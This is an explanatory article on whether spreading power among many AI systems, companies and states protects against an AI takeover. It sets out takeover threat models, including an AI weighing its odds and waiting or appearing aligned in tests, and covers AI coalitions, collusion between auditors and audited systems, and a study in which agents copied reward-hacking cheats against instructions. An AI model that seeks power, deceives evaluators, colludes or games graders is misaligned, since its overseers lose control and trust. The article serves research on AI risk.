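# Decentralisation as a safeguard against AI takeover: how it works, what it costs and how it limits control over the future

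## AI takeover and the ways of preventing it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the world's important decisions against people's will, and people cannot take that control back. Decentralisation means spreading power so that no single actor, human or AI, can overrule all the others. Some people hope it will guard against a takeover, because if many AI systems, companies and governments hold comparable power, any one that tries to seize control has to get past the rest. Others expect that putting powerful AI into many hands makes a catastrophe more likely, and would rather have one authority hold the dangerous capabilities. Both groups usually start from the same account of how a takeover could happen.

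### Why an AI might attempt a takeover

The concern starts with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such goals can endanger people without being hostile to them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes the usual argument that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so an AI that makes plans and understands its situation has a reason to acquire them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. A power-seeking AI would resist efforts to contain it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not resist. Carlsmith's rough personal estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 was about 5% in April 2021 and more than 10% a year later.

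A reason to seek power is still some way from a sufficient reason. In a later essay Carlsmith admits to having left this step too vague, and compares two options: the AI's best plan for going rogue and its best alternative. Take an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She might weigh what the money is worth to her, how she feels about stealing, how likely she is to succeed, how bad it would be to get caught and how content she is with her job. The comparison fits into one line of algebra. Let S be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the steps on the way. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, N the value of carrying on as people intended, and p the probability of success. An attempt pays only if

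p × S + (1 − p) × F > N, which is the same as p > (N − F) / (S − F).

With invented values of S = 100, F = −50 and N = 10, the threshold is 40%. An AI with exactly these goals would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were 60%, but not if it were 20%. So bad goals are not enough to produce a takeover. The AI also needs enough power, relative to everyone who would oppose it, to make the gamble worthwhile. Carlsmith (2021) points out that a misaligned AI with long-term goals may behave well for years after its release because it has not yet had a good enough opportunity, so a clean record is weak evidence about its goals.

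The value of p depends partly on the AI's own abilities and partly on the opposition it faces. An AI could try to break into computers and copy itself onto them, earn or steal money, hire or deceive people, seize automated factories, or threaten people with weapons. Each route has obstacles. For example, whether hacking works depends on the defences of the time, and a factory for advanced chips costs billions and is hard to hide. An AI that still needs human labour, chips and electricity also has something to lose in a fight. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats this dependence formally and concludes that people keep leverage over AI only while they control something it cannot get elsewhere. The paper assumes without showing that AI grows more independent as it grows more capable. If the assumption holds, dependence gives people time to solve alignment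 but cannot replace it.

### One power at the top, or several

In the extreme case, an AI has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Carlsmith explains why so much writing on AI risk begins with this case. An AI that is almost sure to succeed has little reason to be deterred by the risk of failure, and if it has many routes to power, it can choose one that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. Its choice then depends only on whether it would rather rule than not, so even a mild preference for ruling is enough.

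It is much less clear how large a lead would have to be. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the answer depends on the rivals: a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sets a stricter test, requiring an effective answer to every move the opponents could make. A slightly cleverer AI would not meet this test, because many prediction problems become harder so quickly as the number of variables grows that extra computing power brings only small gains. A secure lead may therefore take orders of magnitude more computing power than any rival has. Takahashi adds that, with luck, a temporary lead could become permanent if its holder used it before the others caught up.

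Historical examples are also inconclusive. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One participant cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Others replied that disease and local allies explained much of the Spanish success. Participants also disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world while it alone had atomic bombs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. He concluded that a small project would most plausibly gain a decisive advantage through a fast jump in capability that surprised everyone else.

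An actor that fully uses a decisive advantage creates a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field) or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Because the term concerns only where final authority lies, many people may share that authority, and a singleton could contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does.

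The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several actors hold comparable power and none can dominate. Arnold and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios* also links this term to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and describes a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Several misaligned AIs could still take over between them, competing and bargaining while people have no say. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in the earth's affairs even though no single person or institution rules it. People could also lose influence without any seizure of power, as AI gradually replaces them in the economy, culture and government, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

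### The main strategies

Carlsmith divides the ways of preventing a takeover into motivation control, which shapes what an AI tries to do, and option control, which shapes what it can do. Societies use both against crime when they teach children that stealing is wrong and make theft difficult.

Aligning AI belongs to the first kind. It requires developers to give every sufficiently powerful system goals that would keep it from taking over even if it could, and to notice when they have failed. Noticing failure may be harder, because a misaligned AI has a motive to appear aligned in tests.

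Another strategy is not to build the most dangerous AI, which relies on all rivals holding back. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but *Against Coercion* (2026) notes that no pause followed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed a later call for a moratorium on superintelligence. Critics reply that each state would gain by breaking such an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice superpowers face and finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, depending on how large the winner's advantage is and how uncertain the outcome is. However, the paper acknowledges that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present.

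Governments and developers could instead allow powerful AI and limit what it may do. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes laws against systems that can learn without restriction, copy themselves or form goals of their own. Engineers could also cut an AI off from the physical world, or train it to avoid exercising power. This strategy relies on owners keeping to limits that make their product less useful. It also needs a workable definition of power, which is hard to write when a million copies of one AI could each slightly influence a different voter.

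Another proposal is for a single trusted AI or authority to let other AIs exist and step in only when one of them gathers too much power. For this to work, that AI or authority must be trustworthy, and whoever first builds an AI strong enough for the job must choose to use it that way. The essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* supports this approach by arguing that if most people had AI capable of inventing new weapons, someone would eventually use it destructively, and that preventing this would seem to require surveillance so complete that it would concentrate power anyway.

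Better defences, such as computer security and protection against engineered diseases, reduce the damage any attacker can do, human or AI. Defensive acceleration, proposed by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, would speed up the development of protective technologies that are open to everyone. The strategy relies on defence keeping up with attack, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as an open question whether anyone can shift the balance between them once superintelligence is involved.

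Another way to prevent takeover is to spread power, which lowers p in the algebra above by making sure that an AI with bad goals always faces opponents of similar strength. This relies on those opponents noticing a takeover attempt, being able to stop it, and preferring to stop it. Carlsmith is wary of the last condition when the opponents are AIs, because they might join forces against people or each stop taking instructions.

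A society can use several of these strategies together, and most would support one another. But ordinary incentives work against spreading power more steadily than they work against most of the other strategies. People who have kept power divided in other areas did so deliberately and accepted the drawbacks. Constitutions split authority between branches of government, which makes decisions slower. Engineers of large computer services pay for spare machines in several places so that one breakdown cannot stop everything, and militaries keep nuclear controls off the internet despite some inconvenience. Concentrating power is often more efficient, so a society that wants to keep it divided has to plan for this and continue to accept the drawbacks.

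In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht describes a shift in policy thinking from relying on a few centrally controlled, well-aligned systems towards proposals to give individuals AI that strengthens their own position. Leicht likes these proposals but expects them to struggle, because companies earn more from autonomous systems that customers find hard to replace, and governments that already understand the importance of AI will not readily give up a means of controlling it.

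### What there is to spread

"Spreading power" can refer to at least five different quantities, and an increase in one need not bring an increase in the others.

The most familiar measure of decentralisation is the number of developers. More companies able to build leading AI makes it harder for one to pull far ahead, although Carlsmith points out that it also raises the chance that at least one of them will be careless. The number of distinct models can be much smaller, since a hundred firms can build their products on a single model and inherit its flaws. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, counts several AIs as competitors only if they have different goals and none can destroy or control another. Two other measures are the number of people with the authority to have a model retrained or shut down, and the number of people who use it. The number of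 countries with developers also matters, because developers in the same country answer to the same government even if they compete.

These counts differ widely for ChatGPT. It has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, and early in 2026 OpenAI reported that people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. That page lists eight people on the Foundation's board, and the Foundation has since announced the addition of Paul Christiano and two chief executives from banking. So about a dozen people hold final legal authority over ChatGPT. Ownership is more widely spread than control. When the company completed its restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of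 the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

Users have some power because they can leave for a competitor, but they cannot change the model's goals or switch it off. By contrast, an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It can have thousands of independent operators, though they all start from the same model and whatever faults its training left in it.

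Which of these counts matters depends on what people want from decentralisation, and Bostrom's comparison of a singleton with a divided world suggests two tests. The first is whether spreading power stops a takeover. When a single state goes bad, its neighbours can intervene, take in its emigrants or offer a better example, but a bad singleton has no neighbours. The second is whether spreading power leaves anyone able to steer, that is, to see where the world is heading and act together to change its course. A good singleton could end arms races and other contests that independent powers may be unable to stop, even when stopping would leave all of them better off.

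## How a balance of power among AI systems could stop a takeover

Suppose five companies each run a leading AI system of about equal strength, and one system starts seizing the other companies' data centres. A balance of power stops the takeover only if someone notices before the attempt has gone too far, whoever notices has a reason to resist, and the resisters can coordinate and are together stronger than the attacker. The number of systems is therefore a poor guide to safety on its own.

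Carlsmith expects a world with powerful AI to be much better at detecting misbehaviour than the world of 2021, partly because people will use AI to detect it. Detection helps most when it comes early. A laboratory can shut down its AI if it sees the AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers may be very hard to remove. Some ways of gaining power are easy to hide, however, since an AI could move money through a shell company or pose as a person online.

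An AI can have reason to resist another system's takeover even without good values. A system devoted to curing cancer and a system devoted to its owner's profits would both lose if a third took all the computers. This appeals to people who doubt that developers will align every system. However, self-interest also gives each system, and each company behind it, a reason to leave the resistance to others.

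Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, test the theory that no state comes to dominate the others because the threat of domination makes them resist, either by forming alliances or by copying the strongest state's weapons and institutions. The book covers eight cases from before modern times or outside Europe, including Assyria, Rome and the Warring States of ancient China. In these cases, one state usually came to dominate. The editors offer several explanations. Resisting uses up a state's resources but also protects states that contribute nothing, so those far from the danger may leave it to those nearby. Other states join the stronger side for a share of the gains, or because they expect to lose. Rulers may also be unsure which ambitious neighbour is the real threat, and a would-be conqueror can offer its opponents separate deals. Modern Europe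 kept its balance partly because new powers, such as Russia and the United States, joined from its edges. AI systems might combine against a threat faster than ancient kingdoms did, but this record gives little reason to expect them to do so automatically.

An AI that expects the others to combine against it may decide that attempting a takeover isn't worth the risk. But it keeps its goals and can wait. Carlsmith points out that it might reconsider if other misaligned systems disrupted society badly enough, so even a failed attempt by one AI could encourage the next.

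### More powerful than anybody, or than everybody

In December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a talk in San Diego about worlds with many competing AIs. He stressed the big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody". An AI with 30% of all power, facing five rivals with 14% each, would beat any one of them but lose to all five together. Rivals can stop the leading AI by joining forces only while it is weaker than all of them combined.

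Millidge compares coalitions to frequency-dependent selection, in which a species' evolutionary success depends on how common it is. As one species becomes more common, others gain more from evolving ways to counter it. For example, a predator that specialises in the most common prey finds plenty of food, and that prey loses some of its advantage. Rarer species with different strategies then do better, and the ecosystem settles into a mixture. Even among plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean with few separate niches, no single type has displaced the rest. Millidge sees this as a continuous version of everyone in politics banding together against whoever is taking over.

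The comparison shows how a leader can meet growing resistance without anyone planning it. But selection takes many generations, while a takeover could be quick and would need to succeed only once. Frequency-dependent selection also preserves variety in general without protecting any particular species from extinction.

Millidge himself doubts that the balance would last. He argues that no ancient empire grew to cover the world, even though conquered land supplies soldiers for further conquest, because large empires are hard to coordinate. A pharaoh who sends a general to seize new territory risks creating a rival, and the officials who govern it may keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Without the coordination problems that limited empires, a leading AI might go from being stronger than any one rival to being stronger than all of them combined,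 and do so faster than any state could. Millidge expects the chance of a singleton to grow over time, because a singleton is unlikely to end once it forms.

### When AI systems would cooperate

A coalition works only if its members can rely on one another. Millidge lists the conditions under which cooperation evolved among people. AIs seem likely to remember and communicate better than people, but it is less clear that they would meet other conditions.

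The most doubtful condition is that the agents have roughly equal power. An agent much stronger than the rest can ignore their objections, so it gains little from cooperating. AI capabilities could become very unequal if one system improves quickly or obtains far more computing power than the others.

Cooperation also needs gains from trade. People want many different things, so two people can usually find an exchange that suits both. Millidge contrasts them with an AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staplers. These two have much less to offer each other, and both could use the same metal. They might still agree to avoid a war that would destroy resources they both want, but this is a weaker reason to form an alliance than gains from trade.

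Memory and reputation matter because cheating often pays when two agents will never meet again. The simplest calculation compares an immediate gain with later losses. Let g be what an agent gains by cheating once, c the value it loses in each later round because others stop cooperating, and d the chance that each round leads to another. The expected number of later rounds is d / (1 − d), so cheating pays only if

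g > c × d / (1 − d).

If d is 0.9, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the value of nine rounds of cooperation. AIs could live indefinitely and keep complete records of one another's behaviour, which would bring d close to 1, so a cheater would lose a great deal of future cooperation. A successful takeover is an exception because the winner no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The value of each round, c, falls to zero, and a bad reputation does the winner no harm.

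AIs could communicate by passing their internal representations to each other without first turning them into words. This might let them form a coalition in the short time available. It would also make it easier for them to merge their goals and become a single agent, which Millidge notes would change the game theory completely.

Coalition members also need ways to detect deception, because some of them may secretly be working for the attacker. People judge honesty from words, behaviour and facial expressions, which don't reveal much. AIs might be able to inspect one another's code and internal states, and Millidge thinks this could make deception almost impossible. It is uncertain whether such inspection would work against an AI that is trying to hide its intentions.

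Humans have also been able to cooperate partly because they cannot work out the consequences of every theft, and so follow rules such as "do not steal". A sufficiently capable AI might instead keep calculating the best moment to betray its allies. Millidge allows that this moment might never come, but the allies would be relying on a calculation whose result could change.

### A simple threshold model

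A short calculation shows how much protection a balance could give if it worked. Take the five equally strong systems again. Suppose that each is misaligned with probability 10%, independently of the others, and that a takeover needs more than half of all power. At least three of the five must then be misaligned, and the chance of this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.9%. The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or which four systems go wrong. If a single system held all the power, the risk would be 10%, nearly twelve times as high.

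This result rests on several assumptions:

- Power adds up and the larger side always wins, so attackers have no advantage over defenders and one or two misaligned systems cannot do irreparable harm.
- Five developers are each as careful as a single developer would have been.
- The systems' flaws are independent. Systems that share training data or methods could go wrong together.
- All misaligned systems join the same takeover. This is pessimistic, because their goals may conflict.
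- All aligned systems notice in time and fight on people's side. This is optimistic, for the reasons that balancing so often failed among states.
- No system gains a larger share of power or merges with another.
- Chance decides only once which systems are misaligned. If developers replaced all five systems ten times, with new independent flaws each time, the total risk across the ten generations would be about 8%. For a single system replaced ten times it would be 65%.

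The benefit also depends on most systems being trustworthy. If each has a 30% chance of being misaligned, having five systems instead of one lowers the risk from 30% to about 16%. At 50%, having five makes no difference. At 60%, it raises the risk to about 68%, because a majority of the systems is then likely to be misaligned.

Unequal shares weaken the protection too, as the following cases show. Each system still has a 10% chance of being misaligned.

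| How power is divided | What a takeover needs | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| One system has everything | That system | 10% |
| Five systems have 20% each | Any three | 0.9% |
| One has 40% and four have 15% each | The largest and any other, or all four smaller ones | 3.4% |
| One has 52% and four have 12% each | The largest | 10% |

In the last case the four smaller systems make no difference to whether a takeover succeeds, because they can neither stop the largest system if it is misaligned nor take over without it. Having four competitors therefore gives no protection in this model if one company's AI is more powerful than the others combined.

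Five may be a realistic number of AI systems. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten different AIs would then decide almost everything. In the threshold model, a million copies of an AI count as one system because they share the same flaws.

### The case for keeping power divided

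Many supporters of divided power would hold their view whatever the exact probabilities. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a political case for dividing power in *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He argues that the United States has thrived for 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints or geniuses. He thinks nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including AI itself, because a model's good character cannot replace democracy. In his view, an aligned AI that looked after people and decided what resources to give them would be close to a benevolent dictator.

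Barak works on AI safety and considers the risks real, but he also worries about what people will give up to avoid them. There were many Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the US National Security Agency was facing real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. Barak thinks, in hindsight, that the loss of freedom was not worth it. He expects an attempt at perfect safety to fail and to take away people's liberty as well. He also distrusts plans to concentrate power first and share it later, because bloody revolutions so often end in authoritarian rule. The comparison with past threats is weaker for an AI takeover, because people who had permanently lost control could not correct the mistake afterwards.

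Barak concedes that the technology is pushing towards concentration. Computers became small and cheap in the 1970s, but AI improves with more computing power, data and electricity, so it is moving into ever larger data centres. He accepts that concentration may be the default but replies that people, institutions and legislators can still choose differently, though his essay does not settle how they would do so.

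"Safety is error correction," Andy Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He argues that medicine and aviation progressed because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Training a leading AI model now costs billions of dollars, and universities have almost no access to the most advanced systems, so fewer outsiders can look for errors. He gives the example of an Anthropic policy that allowed a product to give worse answers, without saying so, to users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski was troubled that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make.

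Konwinski does not want openness regardless of the risks, and he agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic funding, where scientists could work on the most advanced AI without joining a private laboratory. He says it would have less money than the largest companies. It would therefore add little strength to a coalition against a misaligned AI, but it could help people notice dangerous flaws early. Error correction has a limit here, because people would have no chance to apply the lessons of a successful takeover in the way aviation engineers use a crash to improve the next aeroplane.

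Holden Karnofsky described how AIs could do some of this checking themselves in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Suppose an AI with hidden aims discovers a security flaw and keeps it secret for later use. Developers could train other AIs only to find and fix such flaws, and reward them more for revealing one than for almost anything else. They could also run several of these AIs and reward each for flaws the others missed, so an AI that kept a flaw secret would risk another reporting it first. Other systems could criticise plans, carry out random audits or examine each other's internal workings. Even weaker AIs would be useful, because a deceptive system would have to fool many different observers as well as people.

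Karnofsky also gives two ways this could fail. The auditing AIs might serve their own aims better by colluding with the systems they audit. People might also be unable to judge the disputes, like an eight-year-old who hears one adult accuse another of lying. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* he says the uncertain factors that seem most important to him include the dynamics of AI checks and balances, how cautious the main actors are, and whether AI capability might jump suddenly.

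### Whether the balance would protect people

AIs could hold each other in check and still ignore people. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, is more hopeful. *Welcome New Players*, part of its book *Gaming the Future*, describes civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, which combines the abilities of many people and institutions. It says civilisation increasingly favours voluntary exchanges that leave each side better off by its own standards. On this view, AIs could join civilisation as new participants, so nobody would need to replace it with a singleton (a single agent in overall control).

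The blogger Peter McCluskey answers the book in *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (Bayesian Investor, 2022). Like Carlsmith, he points to chimpanzees, who gain little from a better balance of power among humans. Cats have done better, since they get people to feed them and often to pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats have no influence over this. It is also unclear what would count as voluntary. The waste heat from a large enough AI population could make the earth much harder for people to live on without any AI breaking a contract. McCluskey concludes that checks and balances among AIs would at best leave people in a precarious position.

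McCluskey considers a scenario in which developers build a huge number of AIs, each with roughly human values apart from a few random errors. If the errors were unrelated and the AIs had equal bargaining power, the errors would cancel out and the AIs' consensus would match what people want. He calls it wildly optimistic to expect the errors to be mostly unrelated.

Readers raised the same objection in an online discussion of Millidge's talk. One wrote that corporations make agreements and protect their reputations, but that a world with only corporations in it would be dead. In reply, a commenter who appears to be Millidge accepted that cooperation among AIs "doesn't have to involve humans". In the talk he had suggested aligning as many AIs as possible, so that they would have strong reasons to band together against any that weren't aligned. He had also made the much more speculative suggestion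 of connecting human brains to computers so that people could take part directly.

The objection is more serious when fewer AIs are on people's side. In the threshold model, most of them usually are, so people are safe even with no strength of their own. If all five systems were misaligned and had conflicting goals, they might still prevent each other from ruling. But Carlsmith considers people's position tenuous once nearly all the most capable systems seek power and drive most economic and scientific growth.

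People might have some leverage even if hostile AIs held most of the power. If two such AIs each had 45% of all power and people had 10%, neither AI would have a majority, but either could gain one with people's help. Even a small share could therefore decide the outcome. But the AIs could also agree to divide the world between themselves, and people would be safe only as long as they made no such deal. Carlsmith doubts that sharing power with misaligned AIs would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would have reason to keep acquiring more.

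*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats people as a separate part of the balance of power, alongside the state, enterprises and AI, and examines whether each of the four can check the others. The law would divide power among them, and public institutions could revise or withdraw AI's powers as conditions changed. This would protect people only while those institutions could manage without the AI. A government that needed an AI system to run the electricity grid or the army would find it very hard to withdraw that system's powers.

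## Why many AI systems may fail or collude together

In the threshold model, five equal AI systems cut the risk of a takeover from 10% to about 0.9%. That result assumed that each system's flaws were unrelated to the others'. Real systems have a lot in common, so several can fail at once for the same reason, which researchers call correlated failure. Systems with different flaws could also work together against people, which is collusion.

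### What AI systems have in common

In the simplest case, the systems are all copies of one model and share its flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this concern in 2021. If many institutions rely on the same model, their errors become perfectly correlated and the institutions lose the benefit of having many decision-makers.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents running the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions in a market where they could bet against each other. Their errors were so similar that together they had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent working alone (70.2%).

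Models from different companies have less in common, but they still learn from much of the same public text, and their developers use similar methods to make them follow instructions. Developers also train new models on the outputs of existing ones (distillation), which can pass on the older models' habits. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that traced hidden similarities between model families to shared training text, distillation and alignment methods.

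Companies may also use the same chips, software libraries or data centres. A fault or break-in at a shared supplier could affect several AI systems at once, even if their goals differ, including the ones people were relying on to resist a takeover.

### The threshold model with a shared flaw

Suppose that half the time a common cause decides the outcome for all five systems: they are all misaligned, with probability 10%, or all aligned. The other half of the time their flaws are independent, as before. The risk of a takeover is then

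0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.00856 = 0.0543,

or about 5.4%, which is more than six times the risk with independent flaws. Adding more systems shrinks only the second term, so the risk can never fall below 5%.

| How often a common cause decides | Risk with 5 systems | Risk with 11 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 10% of the time | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 50% of the time | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

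Once systems share flaws half the time, making them less alike helps far more than building more of them. The added risk from shared flaws also grows over time. If developers replaced all five systems ten times, the total risk would be about 43%, compared with 8% if the flaws were independent.

The first column of the table shows how often a common cause decides. In this model, that number also equals the correlation between any two systems' failures, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. Researchers have measured such correlations for wrong answers but not for hidden bad goals, which might be more or less correlated than mistakes on a test.

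### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will often agree simply by both being right. In a comparison of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second comparison of 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the models agreed on 42% of their joint mistakes, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead otherwise unrelated systems.

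In the larger comparison, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 7 or 8 percentage points, and so did sharing an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They used a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, and compared each model only with similarly capable models from other developers.

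This matters for plans to have AIs check each other. Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. An AI auditor may therefore be worst at noticing the flaws it shares with the system it audits.

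One possible explanation is that, as models improve, the errors peculiar to each model disappear faster than the errors they all share. *Three Ceilings* assumes this in its model. If this is right, shared errors could become rarer while making up a larger proportion of the errors that remain. Each model would then be safer individually, but adding another would provide less extra protection.

The trend may not hold for every kind of task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But programs by different models still failed the same tests much more often than they would have by chance, and the overlap was greater on unusual inputs such as the largest allowed values. This is discouraging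 for safety because a takeover attempt would also be an unusual situation.

### How much protection a group of models gives

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation:

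k / (1 + (k − 1) × c) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more similar judges could not make the panel worth more than 1 / c, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Kohli estimated that human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, so people also share errors, but less than these models do. As a rough illustration, using a correlation of 0.39 in the threshold model gives a takeover risk of about 4.4% with five systems.

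Some shared failures come from the task itself. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million test inputs, and at least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Similarly, if developers all gave their AIs the same unclear instruction about when to obey people, the AIs might misread it in the same way even if they shared no training data.

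Correlated failures reduce the benefit of using a group but don't eliminate it. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the combinations never failed. Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller benefit: voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

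Choosing models carefully can reduce shared mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce their answers by testing how well a compression program could shorten pairs of their responses together. Groups of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. The improvement is modest, but the method needs only the models' outputs, so outsiders could use it without knowing how companies trained the models. After accounting for this kind of diversity, the researchers found that choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not reduce shared mistakes.

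### How alike open-ended answers are

To see how models answer when they have more freedom than a multiple-choice test allows, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave them 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with a score near 1 for answers that mean almost the same. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different companies sometimes used the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but suggested shared data or training on text written by other AIs.

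These scores are less dramatic than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to zero because such answers don't share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. About half of these pairs scored above 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this comparison doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made the models' answers more varied, so some of the sameness comes from how people use the models.

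### How cheating spread from one AI to others

Systems can also become more alike after their release, by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting faults in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test.

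When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, which showed whether automatic tests had accepted each piece. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents also copied rejected cheats. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

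Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and placed one cheater in every network. No labels showed whether the tests had accepted any of the work. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Agents may have treated an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, since many cited acceptance in their written reasoning. Seeing a cheat also showed them a way to pass the faulty test, which honest work could not pass. In either case, the agents' training did not change during the experiments. Developers who tested each agent alone would have seen a fairly low rate of cheating and missed what happened in a group. Systems whose flaws seem independent in separate tests could also fail together once they share their work.

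Some of the results are encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Differences between developers can therefore matter a great deal, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. Early warnings also helped. In one experiment, an honest agent's message to the team reduced the number of cheats from 54 out of 84 to 18. But once the tests had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

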